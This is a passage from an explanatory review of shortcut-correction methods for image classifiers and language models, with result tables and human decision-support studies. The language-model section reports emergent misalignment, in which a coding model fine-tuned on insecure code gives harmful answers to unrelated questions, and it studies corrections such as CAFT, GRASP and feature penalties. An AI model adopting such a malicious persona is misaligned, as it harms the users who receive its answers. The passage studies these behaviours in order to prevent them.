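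| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean of the nine | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

CFKD had the best average group accuracy in six of the nine settings, and it was the only method that helped much on the blond-hair task. P-ClArC and Group DRO had smaller gains but raised the average in all nine. On asymmetric Camelyon17, RR-ClArC and CFKD did not raise the average. DFR had the highest average there, but P-ClArC and Group DRO were within a point of it, and Group DRO had much higher worst-group accuracy than DFR.

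A method with higher average accuracy can also do worse on its weakest group. On the symmetric Camelyon17 slides, CFKD's average accuracy was 6.6 points higher than P-ClArC's, but its worst-group accuracy was 16.7 points lower. A hospital whose patients mostly fell into that group would be better off with P-ClArC.

### What the common cases lost

Delzer and Bender do not list the accuracy on each group, but the two figures they publish, the average and the lowest group accuracy, set an upper limit on a corrected network's accuracy on common cases. For RR-ClArC on symmetric Camelyon17, the four group accuracies average 81.3%, so they add up to 325.2. Each of the two minority groups scored at least 68.7%, so the two majority groups add up to at most 187.8, an average of at most 93.9%.

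The uncorrected network scored 99.0% on validation slides, nearly all of them common. If it also scored 99% on the common test slides, it must have averaged 11.6% on the rare ones. The same arithmetic then gives the lowest share of rare slides at which each correction could break even:

| Correction | Highest possible accuracy on common slides | Lowest possible break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| RR-ClArC | 93.9% | 8% |
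| Group DRO | 91.3% | 15% |
| P-ClArC | 81.6% | 25% |
| DFR and CFKD | 100% | No minimum |

If 2% of slides broke the link, as in training, the first three corrections would therefore lower overall accuracy. P-ClArC, the explanation-based method that most reliably raised the average group accuracy, would raise overall accuracy only if at least a quarter of the slides broke the link. The figures don't show whether DFR and CFKD would lower overall accuracy.

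The loss of accuracy depends on the dataset as well as the method. On symmetric Squares, the same calculation gives Group DRO an accuracy of at most 72.3% on common images, which the uncorrected network classified almost perfectly. Delzer and Bender plotted the networks' decisions for every combination of square and background brightness, and the plots confirm that Group DRO got more rare cases right but some common ones wrong. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC improved on rare cases on Squares without that loss.

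### Why the methods did unequally well

DFR was the fastest and simplest method, but it often hardly changed the last layer. The network usually classified all 32 images in the balanced set correctly before retraining, so the loss was almost zero. On the follicles, the network started at 81.6% accuracy, which left errors to correct, and average accuracy rose by ten points. The recommended practice for DFR is to retrain on images the network has not been trained on. Delzer and Bender had too few images to set any aside, so their comparison probably understates what DFR can do.

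Group DRO had a similar problem because it was applied to finished networks, whereas developers normally use it from the start of training. It can change every layer and uses all the training images, which may explain why it outperformed DFR. It often needed several hundred passes through the data, but the datasets were so small that no run took longer than two hours.

P-ClArC took at most 25 passes, usually a minute or two. RR-ClArC sometimes took over 200, and small changes to its settings could change the result drastically. Settings that worked on one version of a dataset could fail on the other. With so few rare validation images, RR-ClArC's longer search also made it more likely that the chosen settings had scored well by chance.

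CFKD adds new examples of the rare combinations, while the other methods have only eight. It also used the most resources, because it needs an image generator and thousands of edits.

### Inferred group labels

In practice a developer may have to infer the group labels. Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, the method that clusters heatmaps, in the five settings where it gave usable ones. The table shows average group accuracy with true labels, then with inferred ones:

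| Setting | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

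Over these five settings, mean accuracy fell by 0.8 points (Group DRO) to 3.9 points (DFR). These losses are modest, but the table omits the four settings where SpRAy failed and these methods would have needed manual labels. Averages also obscure losses in individual groups. On asymmetric Camelyon17, P-ClArC with inferred labels raised average accuracy slightly, while worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 32.2%.

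Wrong labels hurt RR-ClArC the most. On the follicle task, it scored below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. On the smile task, another of its 20 best-scoring settings would have scored about as well as the method did with true labels. The concept direction was therefore still usable, but the mislabelled validation images had led to the wrong choice of settings.

The results on Squares suggest that chance has a large effect on all these numbers. The inferred labels were almost identical to the true ones, yet switching between them changed RR-ClArC's average by seven points on the symmetric version and P-ClArC's by nine on the asymmetric one. Small differences between methods in the main comparison should carry little weight, especially since each setting had only one network.

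### How far to trust CFKD's lead

The teacher in this comparison was a network trained on balanced data, not a person. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists a family of corrections that transfer knowledge from such a teacher to another network, and CFKD as tested here nearly belongs to this family. A developer who had this teacher could use it instead of the flawed network.

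Sidney Bender also devised CFKD, so the comparison favouring it is not independent. But the other methods had some advantages in the comparison. They had true group labels for every image, and the two ClArC methods had an extensive search for the best settings, while CFKD ran for one round with mostly standard settings.

The October 2025 study of CFKD by Bender and colleagues covers five of the same settings, and its figures for CFKD, P-ClArC and Group DRO are identical, so it isn't a second confirmation. The DFR figures differ by about nine points on both symmetric Camelyon17 (71.9% against 63.2%) and the follicles (73.3% against 82.7%). This is a large discrepancy for a method with almost nothing to tune, though the uncorrected follicle network also differed between the studies.

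That study does add evidence about why CFKD works. On a version of Squares with a weaker shortcut, the team tried a human teacher, a teacher that used masks of the valid feature, and a teacher that accepted or rejected edits at random. The human and mask-based teachers improved the network, and the random one reduced its accuracy to chance. Adding generated images without feedback left accuracy unchanged in three of the five settings. So the gain came from the teacher's judgments, and a person could supply them, at least for a task as simple as telling a dark square from a bright one.

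The editing algorithm matters as much as the teacher. With three older algorithms, CFKD's average on the symmetric Camelyon17 slides was 55.3%, 50.8% and 48.4%, never above the uncorrected model's 55.3%. Only the newer Smooth Counterfactual Explorer raised it, to 78.7%. On the smile task, however, one of the older algorithms did almost as well as the new one, so success on one dataset is weak evidence of success on another.

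CFKD also improved accuracy less on a larger pretrained network. Bender and colleagues tested UNI, a model pretrained on pathology images, on the same slides. With only a new last layer, UNI scored 70.6% uncorrected, 73.6% after DFR and 75.2% after CFKD. Pretraining had already removed much of the fault, but the small network still scored higher than UNI after CFKD.

Regardless of these margins, CFKD's one clear advantage is that it still works when the shortcut matches the label in every training image. The other four methods can't run in that case.

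### Why removing an invalid cue can lower accuracy

Correcting a shortcut can lower accuracy if the cue adds real information or if the correction also damages valid features. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, found that accuracy can fall even when the valid features fully determine the answer and the correction leaves them intact. This is because, with too few training examples, the cue can make up for information missing from the training data.

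In the smallest example, the true answer is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are valid features. The cue is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this training example, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares.

1. Without the cue, the model gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ a weight of 0. It predicts 2z₁.
2. With the cue, the model splits the weight and gives 1 to z₁ and 1 to s, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². It predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂.

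The correct weight on z₂ is 2, so the model without the cue is off by 2 and the model with it is off by |α − 2|. If α is 2, the cue makes every prediction right and removing it does harm, but if α is −2, the cue doubles the error and removing it helps. The training example is the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell from it which one holds.

Khani and Liang proved a general version of this for linear models with fewer examples than features. Removing the cue hurts accuracy when the cue and the answer are related in much the same way in the directions that the training data cover and in those that they don't. This can happen even with balanced data, when the cue and the answer are independent in both training and testing.

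They then trained small networks on 1,000 labelled portraits to recognise lipstick, with earrings as the shortcut. One network received a separate input that recorded whether the person wore earrings, and the other did not. These are averages over 50 runs:

| Group | Share of portraits | Accuracy with the cue | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
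| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All portraits | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the separate earrings input lowered overall accuracy by one percentage point but raised the unweighted mean accuracy of the four groups from 73.3% to 77.6%. About 32% of these portraits break the link between lipstick and earrings, and removal would have improved overall accuracy if that share had been above roughly 40%. The earrings were still visible in the portraits, so the test removed only the separate input.

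Another test removed 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", from comments that a model had to classify as toxic or harmless. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. On harmless comments, the gap between the terms with the highest and lowest accuracy shrank from 20.5 points to 1.8. However, accuracy on toxic comments containing "gay" fell by 40 points. Some of this drop doesn't reflect worse classification, because human raters had labelled comments such as "username is gay" as toxic, and a fairer model is marked wrong for classifying them as harmless. But other comments are toxic only when they refer to certain groups, and the model misses them when the term is removed.

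Removing one shortcut can also increase reliance on another. If a linear model splits a total weight of 2 equally between a valid feature and two shortcuts, each gets two thirds. Without one of the shortcuts, the other's weight rises to 1. In the portraits, a network with both hair colour and earrings as extra inputs scored 37.0% on people with earrings but no lipstick, compared with 33.3% without the hair colour input.

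Unlabelled data can recover much of the lost accuracy. Khani and Liang used the model with the cue to label 50,000 more examples, then trained a model without the cue on those and the original 1,000. On the portraits, the second model reached 83.2% accuracy overall and kept 58.7% on the worst group. This method suits a hospital with a large archive of undiagnosed slides, although the archive needs to contain tissue that the labelled slides lack.

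### Conditions for keeping accuracy

A correction keeps accuracy on common cases if the valid features predict them as well as the shortcut did. In the tissue example, a network that used only the cells and was right on 95% of slides would lose at most five percentage points on common slides. Its overall accuracy would match the original network's when 5% of slides were rare. If the correction keeps the earlier layers fixed, as P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and DFR do, those layers must already measure the valid features.

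To keep accuracy, the correction must also leave valid features alone. Pahde and colleagues, whose team helped develop the ClArC methods, applied P-ClArC to a larger network, ResNet50, without retraining it. Without the added confounder, accuracy was 83% on digestive tract images and 72% on chest X-rays. Projecting only when the network detected the confounder gave 97% and 81%, and RR-ClArC gave 97% and 82%. Delzer and Bender retrained the layers after the projection, which may be why P-ClArC never lowered the average in their tests.

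Correcting a shortcut lowers accuracy less when the training data are more varied. In a test with pairs of handwritten digits, where the second digit was the shortcut, Khani and Liang found that the gap between the models with and without the cue shrank as the training set grew. Waterbirds has 240 photographs that break the link, which give a model much more to learn from than 16 slides do. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that Learning from Failure, which needs no expert, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 64.9% to 79.1% and average accuracy from 90.7% to 91.9%. With this much data, correction need not lower average accuracy. But having many images doesn't guarantee this, since CBDebug lowered average accuracy by 7.5 points on celebrity portraits.

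A weaker or more local shortcut is easier to correct. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge* (2025) compared several corrections, including Group DRO, on chest X-rays and skin lesions with artificial shortcuts. With every correction, the performance gap between images that followed the shortcut and images that contradicted it was smaller when the shortcut matched 75% of the labels than when it matched 95%. Most corrections worked much less well when the shortcut was spread over the whole image. All of them performed poorly when the shortcut was noise added to the X-rays, perhaps because the noise also destroyed useful texture. The colour cast on the tissue slides in the Camelyon17 example is a hard case because it covers the whole image and matches 98% of the labels.

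Finally, the rare cases that come up in use have to resemble those used for correction and testing. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changed the mix of bird species within the smallest Waterbirds group, and worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most existing methods. On coloured digits, DFR performed substantially worse after a similar change within groups. If all eight purple healthy slides came from one patient, a correction could work well on more slides from that patient and still fail on slides from another.

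## Applying the corrections to language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Like an image network, it turns its input into internal numbers, called activations, so a developer can suppress a concept in them or penalise its use. The expert's job is harder because a concept in text has no outline to mark. In a biography, the word "she", first names and the way writers describe women all reveal the person's gender, and nobody could mask every such clue.

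Developers usually fine-tune a general language model instead of training one from scratch. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a smaller set of examples of one task. A concept that is a shortcut in those examples may be useful for other tasks, so removing it can damage abilities that the examples don't test.

A model can also learn an unwanted disposition instead of an unwanted cue. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model on programs with hidden security flaws, and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions about ethics, history or personal problems, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when they presented the same flawed code as teaching material. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, therefore treat it as a learned shortcut.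 Every example combined a task (writing flawed code) with a persona (someone hiding malicious intent), and the model learned both.

### Sparse autoencoders

An expert cannot reject a concept without first finding it among the activations, and single neurons often mix unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of simpler parts:

x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + … + b

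Each vᵢ is a fixed direction of length 1, called a feature, and fᵢ is how active that feature is on the current token. The vector b is constant. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction of x and penalises the total activity, so only a few features are active at a time. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used 64 times as many features as x has numbers.

A person labels each feature by reading the passages that activate it most, rather than choosing the features in advance. Unlike a concept direction, a feature can therefore reveal a concept that nobody suspected.

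Switching off a feature can also do less damage than the projection used in image networks. Suppose the direction for "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8), the direction for "female" is (0, 1), and a token has 2 units of the first and 3 of the second. Its activations are then (1.2, 4.6). Projecting out "female" gives (1.2, 0), which removes part of "nurse" too. Switching off the feature subtracts only 3 × (0, 1) and leaves (1.2, 1.6), which is 2 units of "nurse". This works only if the autoencoder has split the activations correctly. In Marks and colleagues' model, the reconstruction left 1% to 15% of the variance unexplained, and a shortcut could remain in that part.

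### SHIFT: switching off features for gender

Marks and colleagues used these features in a correction method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Deep Feature Reweighting, Group DRO and the ClArC methods cannot run on such data.

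The method has four steps:

1. The developer estimates how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy. Switching off every feature in turn would take too long, so the estimate multiplies the feature's activity by the gradient of the loss, averaged over several levels of activity.
2. A person inspects the features with the largest effects. For each one, they see the passages that activate it and the tokens that it makes more or less likely.
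3. The developer switches off the features that the person considers irrelevant to the task.
4. The developer can then retrain the classifier on the original data.

The estimate picked out 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. They tested the classifier on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, the gender column shows how often the prediction matched the person's gender, so 50% means gender had no overall influence.

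| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck on the same model | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using the balanced set | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using the balanced set | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

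After retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, although it never used a labelled example of a male nurse or a female professor. Retraining raised its worst-group accuracy by 13 points, probably because the 55 features covered most of what the classifier could learn about gender. Retraining can also bring a shortcut back, as it did when Enouen and Galhotra retrained their text model without changing the data.

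Selecting features by human judgment worked as well as selecting them with gender labels, and better for the worst group. But Marks and colleagues made these judgments themselves, on a dataset they had built around gender, so someone who did not know the shortcut might have done worse. The researchers also tried to apply SHIFT to neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

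### How cleanly a feature isolates a concept

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how much overlap remains between concepts. For each of four parts of speech, they listed the 80 most active neurons in the language model Gemma-2-2B. About 38% of the neurons listed were on all four lists. For a sparse autoencoder with roughly 16,000 features, the share was about 18%, and a larger autoencoder had less overlap.

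A shared feature can still be useful if its activity differs between concepts. Fereidouni and colleagues scored this difference from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (fully separate). On a task with 14 topics, the average score was 0.41 for the model's own neurons, 0.62 for the smaller autoencoder and 0.68 for the larger one.

They then tried to remove one concept at a time while preserving the others. Their method, APP, reduces a feature's activity according to how strongly that level of activity indicates the unwanted concept. For example, if there are only two concepts and a level is three times as common with the unwanted one as with the other, the probability of the unwanted concept is 75%, so APP keeps 25% of the activity.

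On news articles, switching features off completely and reducing them with APP were equally selective. Both lowered accuracy on the target topic by about 60 points more than on the other topics. But switching features off raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 4.8, while APP raised it by 0.2. SHIFT switches features off completely, which may not matter for a classifier that makes a single decision but could harm a model that has to write fluent text.

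*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that feature absorption still occurs in sparse autoencoders, with a narrow feature taking over some of the cases that a broader one should cover. If a feature for "actress" absorbs part of "female", an expert who switches off "female" will miss those cases. The paper also reports that probes trained on sparse features generalise substantially worse to unfamiliar data than probes trained on the model's raw activations.

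### Removing directions during fine-tuning

Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes unwanted directions from a model's activations during fine-tuning. If the later layers never receive the direction representing a malicious persona, strengthening that direction cannot lower the loss, so training does not encourage this. The developer finds candidate directions with either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, which identifies the directions along which activations vary most. A person then interprets the candidates and chooses which to remove.

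Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report results for a coding model with 32 billion parameters (weights), fine-tuned on the insecure code. The intended skill here is writing vulnerable code. This is an odd skill to preserve, but it shows whether a correction can prevent broad misalignment while still letting the model learn the narrow task. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of vulnerable programs from 39.9% to 93.9%, and 4.0% of the model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. With CAFT using principal components, 0.5% of those answers were misaligned and 84.8% of programs were vulnerable. With sparse features, 2.4% of answers were misaligned and 87.3% of programs were vulnerable.

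So the more effective version lowered the intended skill by about nine points. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a roughly tenfold reduction from CAFT on the two models tested, but the reduction from the sparse-feature version is much smaller in these results. The paper also notes that sparse features require a new autoencoder and human interpretation for every model, and that nobody has tested whether CAFT works across a wider range of models.

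### Finding the direction in the weight change

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues looked for the unwanted lesson in the weights instead. Their method, GRASP, applies to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W fixed and learns a small added matrix ΔW for each layer. Each ΔW is a sum of simple parts. Each part measures the input's component along one direction v and adds a proportional amount of another direction u to the output. They assume that the largest part contains the unwanted lesson.

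This follows from three assumptions:

- **Coherence:** every example pushes the unwanted lesson in the same direction, although the strength can vary.
- **Complexity:** the task spreads its push over many directions. Insecure code, for instance, includes many kinds of flaw.
- **Surprise:** the link between the task and the unwanted lesson is new to the general model, so learning it requires large changes to the weights.

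Let s be the average strength of the unwanted push, m the overall size of the task's average push and r the number of directions over which the task spreads. If u₁ and v₁ are the directions that GRASP finds, and u* and v* are the true ones, the guarantee is

|u₁·u*| × |v₁·v*| ≥ 1 − 2m / (s√r) − noise

A left side of 1 means a perfect match. More examples shrink the noise but not the middle term. With s = m and r = 100, the bound is 0.8 before noise. It falls to zero if r drops to 4 or if s drops to a fifth of m, and the guarantee is then empty because any pair of directions satisfies it. A narrow task or an unsurprising link can therefore make the guarantee empty, however much data the developer has.

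Gilligan-Lee and colleagues consider this appropriate, since the theorem then does not imply that a shortcut has been found, but the algorithm still returns a direction. A large, consistent change might also be what the developer wants, such as a model learning to answer in simple language. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that someone with domain knowledge inspect the directions and decide whether to remove them, but they did not test how well people can do this.

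After finding the directions, GRASP discards the first fine-tuned version and starts again. At every training step, it subtracts the part of each layer's gradient that matches u₁ and v₁. The original weights stay as they were, so the model can still use what it had already learned about the persona, but training cannot strengthen it along these directions.

The next table compares GRASP on the insecure code with a version that finds the direction from labelled answers. An epoch is one pass through the data.

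| Method | Misaligned answers | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP did better than either version of CAFT on both measures after three epochs, although the CAFT figures appear to come from earlier published runs. With the labelled direction, misalignment returned during the second epoch, presumably because the model learned another way to represent the persona.

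The advantage was less clear on a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to give subtly bad medical advice. GRASP reduced misalignment on general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%, or from about 20 answers to four. It followed the intended style as well as ordinary fine-tuning did, scoring 2.28 out of 5. A variant of CAFT that used GRASP's directions left more misalignment (1.3%) but scored 2.85 for style.

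The third test used financial advice from Reddit, with 70% of the posts leaning politically right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the measured probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 0.34 to 0.47, while GRASP limited the rise to 0.40. Training on these posts also made the model worse at its task. The score for its financial content fell from 1.69 out of 5 to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.99 with GRASP.

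### Acting on the data, the loss or the update

A model that answers questions about videos can learn a different kind of shortcut, which is to answer from the wording alone. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned such a model on multiple-choice questions about short clips, such as whether an object moves left or right. They first removed every question the original model could reliably answer without the video.

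The model still learned the shortcut. Its accuracy with the video rose from 49.1% to 89.6%, but its accuracy without the video also rose, from 19.3% to 49.8%, where guessing would give about 26%. On Perception Test, a benchmark with different videos and questions, accuracy with the video stayed at 61.1%, while accuracy without it rose from 21.3% to 38.3%.

Their correction, VETO, edits the weight updates during fine-tuning. The developer first runs 400 questions through the original model without the videos and records the inputs to each layer. VETO then finds the directions that hold 95% of the strength of these inputs, on average about 250 out of 3,584. After each training step, it removes the part of the update that acts on these directions, so each layer responds to them exactly as it did before fine-tuning.

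Shin and colleagues compared this with corrections at other points:

| Where the correction acts | Correction | Accuracy with video | Rise in accuracy without video |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.6% | 30.5 points |
| Data | Reshuffle the answer options | 89.4% | 30.2 points |
| Loss | Reduce the gradient where text gives the answer | 83.4% | 13.3 points |
| Loss | Penalise answers that stay as likely without the video | 87.0% | 26.1 points |
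| Update | Remove random directions at every step | 89.6% | 30.4 points |
| Update | VETO, once at the start | 88.7% | 30.0 points |
| Update | VETO, once after training | 82.4% | 2.4 points |
| Update | VETO, at every step | 89.2% | 6.0 points |

Both changes to the loss lowered accuracy and left much of the shortcut in place. Applying VETO at every step removed most of the shortcut with almost no loss of accuracy. Accuracy without the video was still six points higher than the original model's, but this only brought it back to chance, because the filtering had pushed the original model below chance.

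The timing of the projection matters because the shortcut builds up during training. If the update is projected only once, at the start, it can drift back into the blocked directions. Waiting until the end removes those directions after the model has come to depend on them, much like projecting an image network's activations without retraining its head. VETO, applied at every step, scored 64.3% on Perception Test, about three points above ordinary fine-tuning.

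In this experiment, the developer only had to decide that the model should not learn to answer questions about a video from the text of the questions, and nobody judged individual cues. This is convenient when nobody can name the pattern in the wording, but it is crude. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that VETO blocks every new use of the text along those directions, including valid ones.

### A penalty on sparse features

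A change to the loss can work better when it targets specific features inside the model. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter language model on bad advice in fields such as finance and law. They added a penalty on 20 sparse features, which applied only when a feature moved further in the harmful direction than in the original model.

An algorithm rather than an expert chose the features. It selected those that made the original model misbehave when strengthened and improved the misaligned model when reversed. These tests are stronger evidence than a label based on a few passages, because they show what the feature does. Penalising random features did not help, so the benefit depended on which features were penalised.

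One setting of the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six fields, but it also reduced performance on the intended task by about 4% in relative terms and raised the share of incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points. The loss changes in the video experiment penalised the model's answers, which may explain why they had larger side effects.

Misalignment gradually returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, even with a strong penalty and even when they froze every layer after the penalised one. Replacing the activations at the penalised layer with those of the original model removed the misalignment again, so the harmful information was passing through that layer in other features. Adding some of these features to the penalty kept misalignment lower but did not eliminate it. A developer who uses a fixed list of rejected features should therefore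 keep testing for misalignment as training continues.

Some defences supply the unwanted trait during fine-tuning instead of suppressing it. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes two, one that adds the direction for a trait such as "evil" to the activations and one that instructs the model to misbehave. This reduces the pressure on the model to learn the trait itself, and the developer removes the added direction or instruction after training. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's comparison, both defences gave a worse balance between safety and performance on the intended task than the feature penalty did.

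### Letting a user choose what the model learns

Developers often fine-tune assistants on preference data, which pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) built a tool that lists the groups of sparse features that differ most between the chosen and rejected responses. A language model describes each group, and the user decides which lessons to block or strengthen before training starts.

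The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones for features common across the dataset (R² = 0.9, where 1 is perfect), but less closely for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt (R² = 0.58). The tool showed that Dolci, a widely used public dataset, contained examples that teach a model to comply with unsafe requests. Subtracting a score for the unwanted concept from the training reward most consistently restored refusals of harmful requests without adding many refusals of harmless ones.

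Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one formatting habit at a time, such as bold text or emoji, but usually reduced the others too. Corrections based on sparse features had fewer side effects but also reduced the target habit less. A concept such as bold text may be split across several features, so blocking only some of them leaves part of the habit.

They also tried to block four habits that appeared only with certain prompts, including flattery in answers about physics. All four fell on average, but the drop was statistically significant only for invented web links. Flattery in general was already common before the preference training. Strengthening the correction brought it back to roughly that level, and strengthening it further lowered general accuracy without reducing flattery any more.

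## Whether corrections improve the decisions of people who use the model

In most hospitals a pathologist would see the model's answer and then decide whether to accept it. A correction that makes the model more accurate may improve the final diagnoses by much less. Suppose a person is right in a share p of the cases where the model is right, and in a share q of those where it is wrong. If the model's accuracy is a, the person's accuracy is

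ap + (1 − a)q

With p at 90% and q at 60%, raising the model's accuracy by 10 points raises the person's by only three, because the person was already catching many of the model's errors. The correction can also change p and q. People may check a model less carefully once they hear that someone has fixed it, and those who gave the feedback may trust it too much or too little.

### Switching concepts on and off

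A concept bottleneck model predicts from a short list of named concepts, so a user can change one of them and see whether the prediction changes. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps people decide. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and the model's six concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart, with concepts such as "striped chest".

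Each person classified ten items and never learned which answers were right. The model was right on eight of the ten. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four levels of support:

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted class | 81% | 79% |
| Predicted class and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Predicted class and concepts the user could change | 83% | 83% |

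In the email study, people did significantly better with each kind of support than with none, while in the sparrow study only the two versions with concepts helped significantly. Neither version with concepts did significantly better than the predicted class alone in either study. However, when the email model was wrong, people who saw the concepts but could not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the predicted class.

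Participants were more likely to change a concept if the model had got it wrong. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. The gap was smaller for emails, at 22% and 9%, probably because people can disagree about whether an email conveys time pressure. Accuracy on sparrows was 88% when participants changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. On emails, changing concepts made no difference to accuracy.

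About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, significantly better than the 79% among people shown only the predicted class. But this comparison is no longer randomized, since the people who used the feature may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues point out that excluding such participants made no difference in the email study. That is a partial answer at best, because motivated people may gain more from a task with clear concepts.

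The model's errors still misled people. Participants who could change the sparrow concepts were right on 89% of the birds that the model classified correctly and 60% of those that it got wrong. The published averages imply that people without any support were right on between 65% and 73% of the birds that the model got wrong, although the difference between the two groups on these birds was not statistically significant.

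### Dermatologists and card players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar tool on 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each participant judged ten photographs of either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, and could use sliders to adjust concepts such as "plaque" and "scale". The model was right on seven of the ten.

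Seven of the 12 doctors used the sliders. They scored 78.6% and the other five scored 78.0%, but the groups are far too small for a useful comparison. Only 14 of the 93 adjustments changed the model's prediction. The adjustments often made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's diagnosis, which suggests that the model weighted the concepts differently from the doctors.

When doctors used a slider to adjust a concept on a photograph, their diagnosis matched the model's first prediction 66% of the time, compared with 82% on the other photographs. Furby and colleagues conclude that using the sliders helped doctors trust the model about as much as it deserved. The doctors may also have used the sliders because they already disagreed with the model.

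In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from either an accurate model or a flawed one. The accurate model chose the right move about 99% of the time and the flawed one about 81%. The table shows how often players made the move that a strategy guide recommends:

| What the player had | Accurate model | Flawed model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move | 84.6% | 78.1% |
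| Suggested move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| The same with sliders, which the player did not use | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| The same with sliders, which the player used | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Seeing the concepts improved play significantly. Using the sliders did not improve it significantly, but the pattern is plausible because players had something to correct only when the model was flawed. Each combination of model and support had just 13 players, and the last two rows split such a group further. Players also agreed with the model more often in games where they had used the sliders, and Furby and colleagues warn that some of this extra trust was misplaced.

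### Choosing where the model looks

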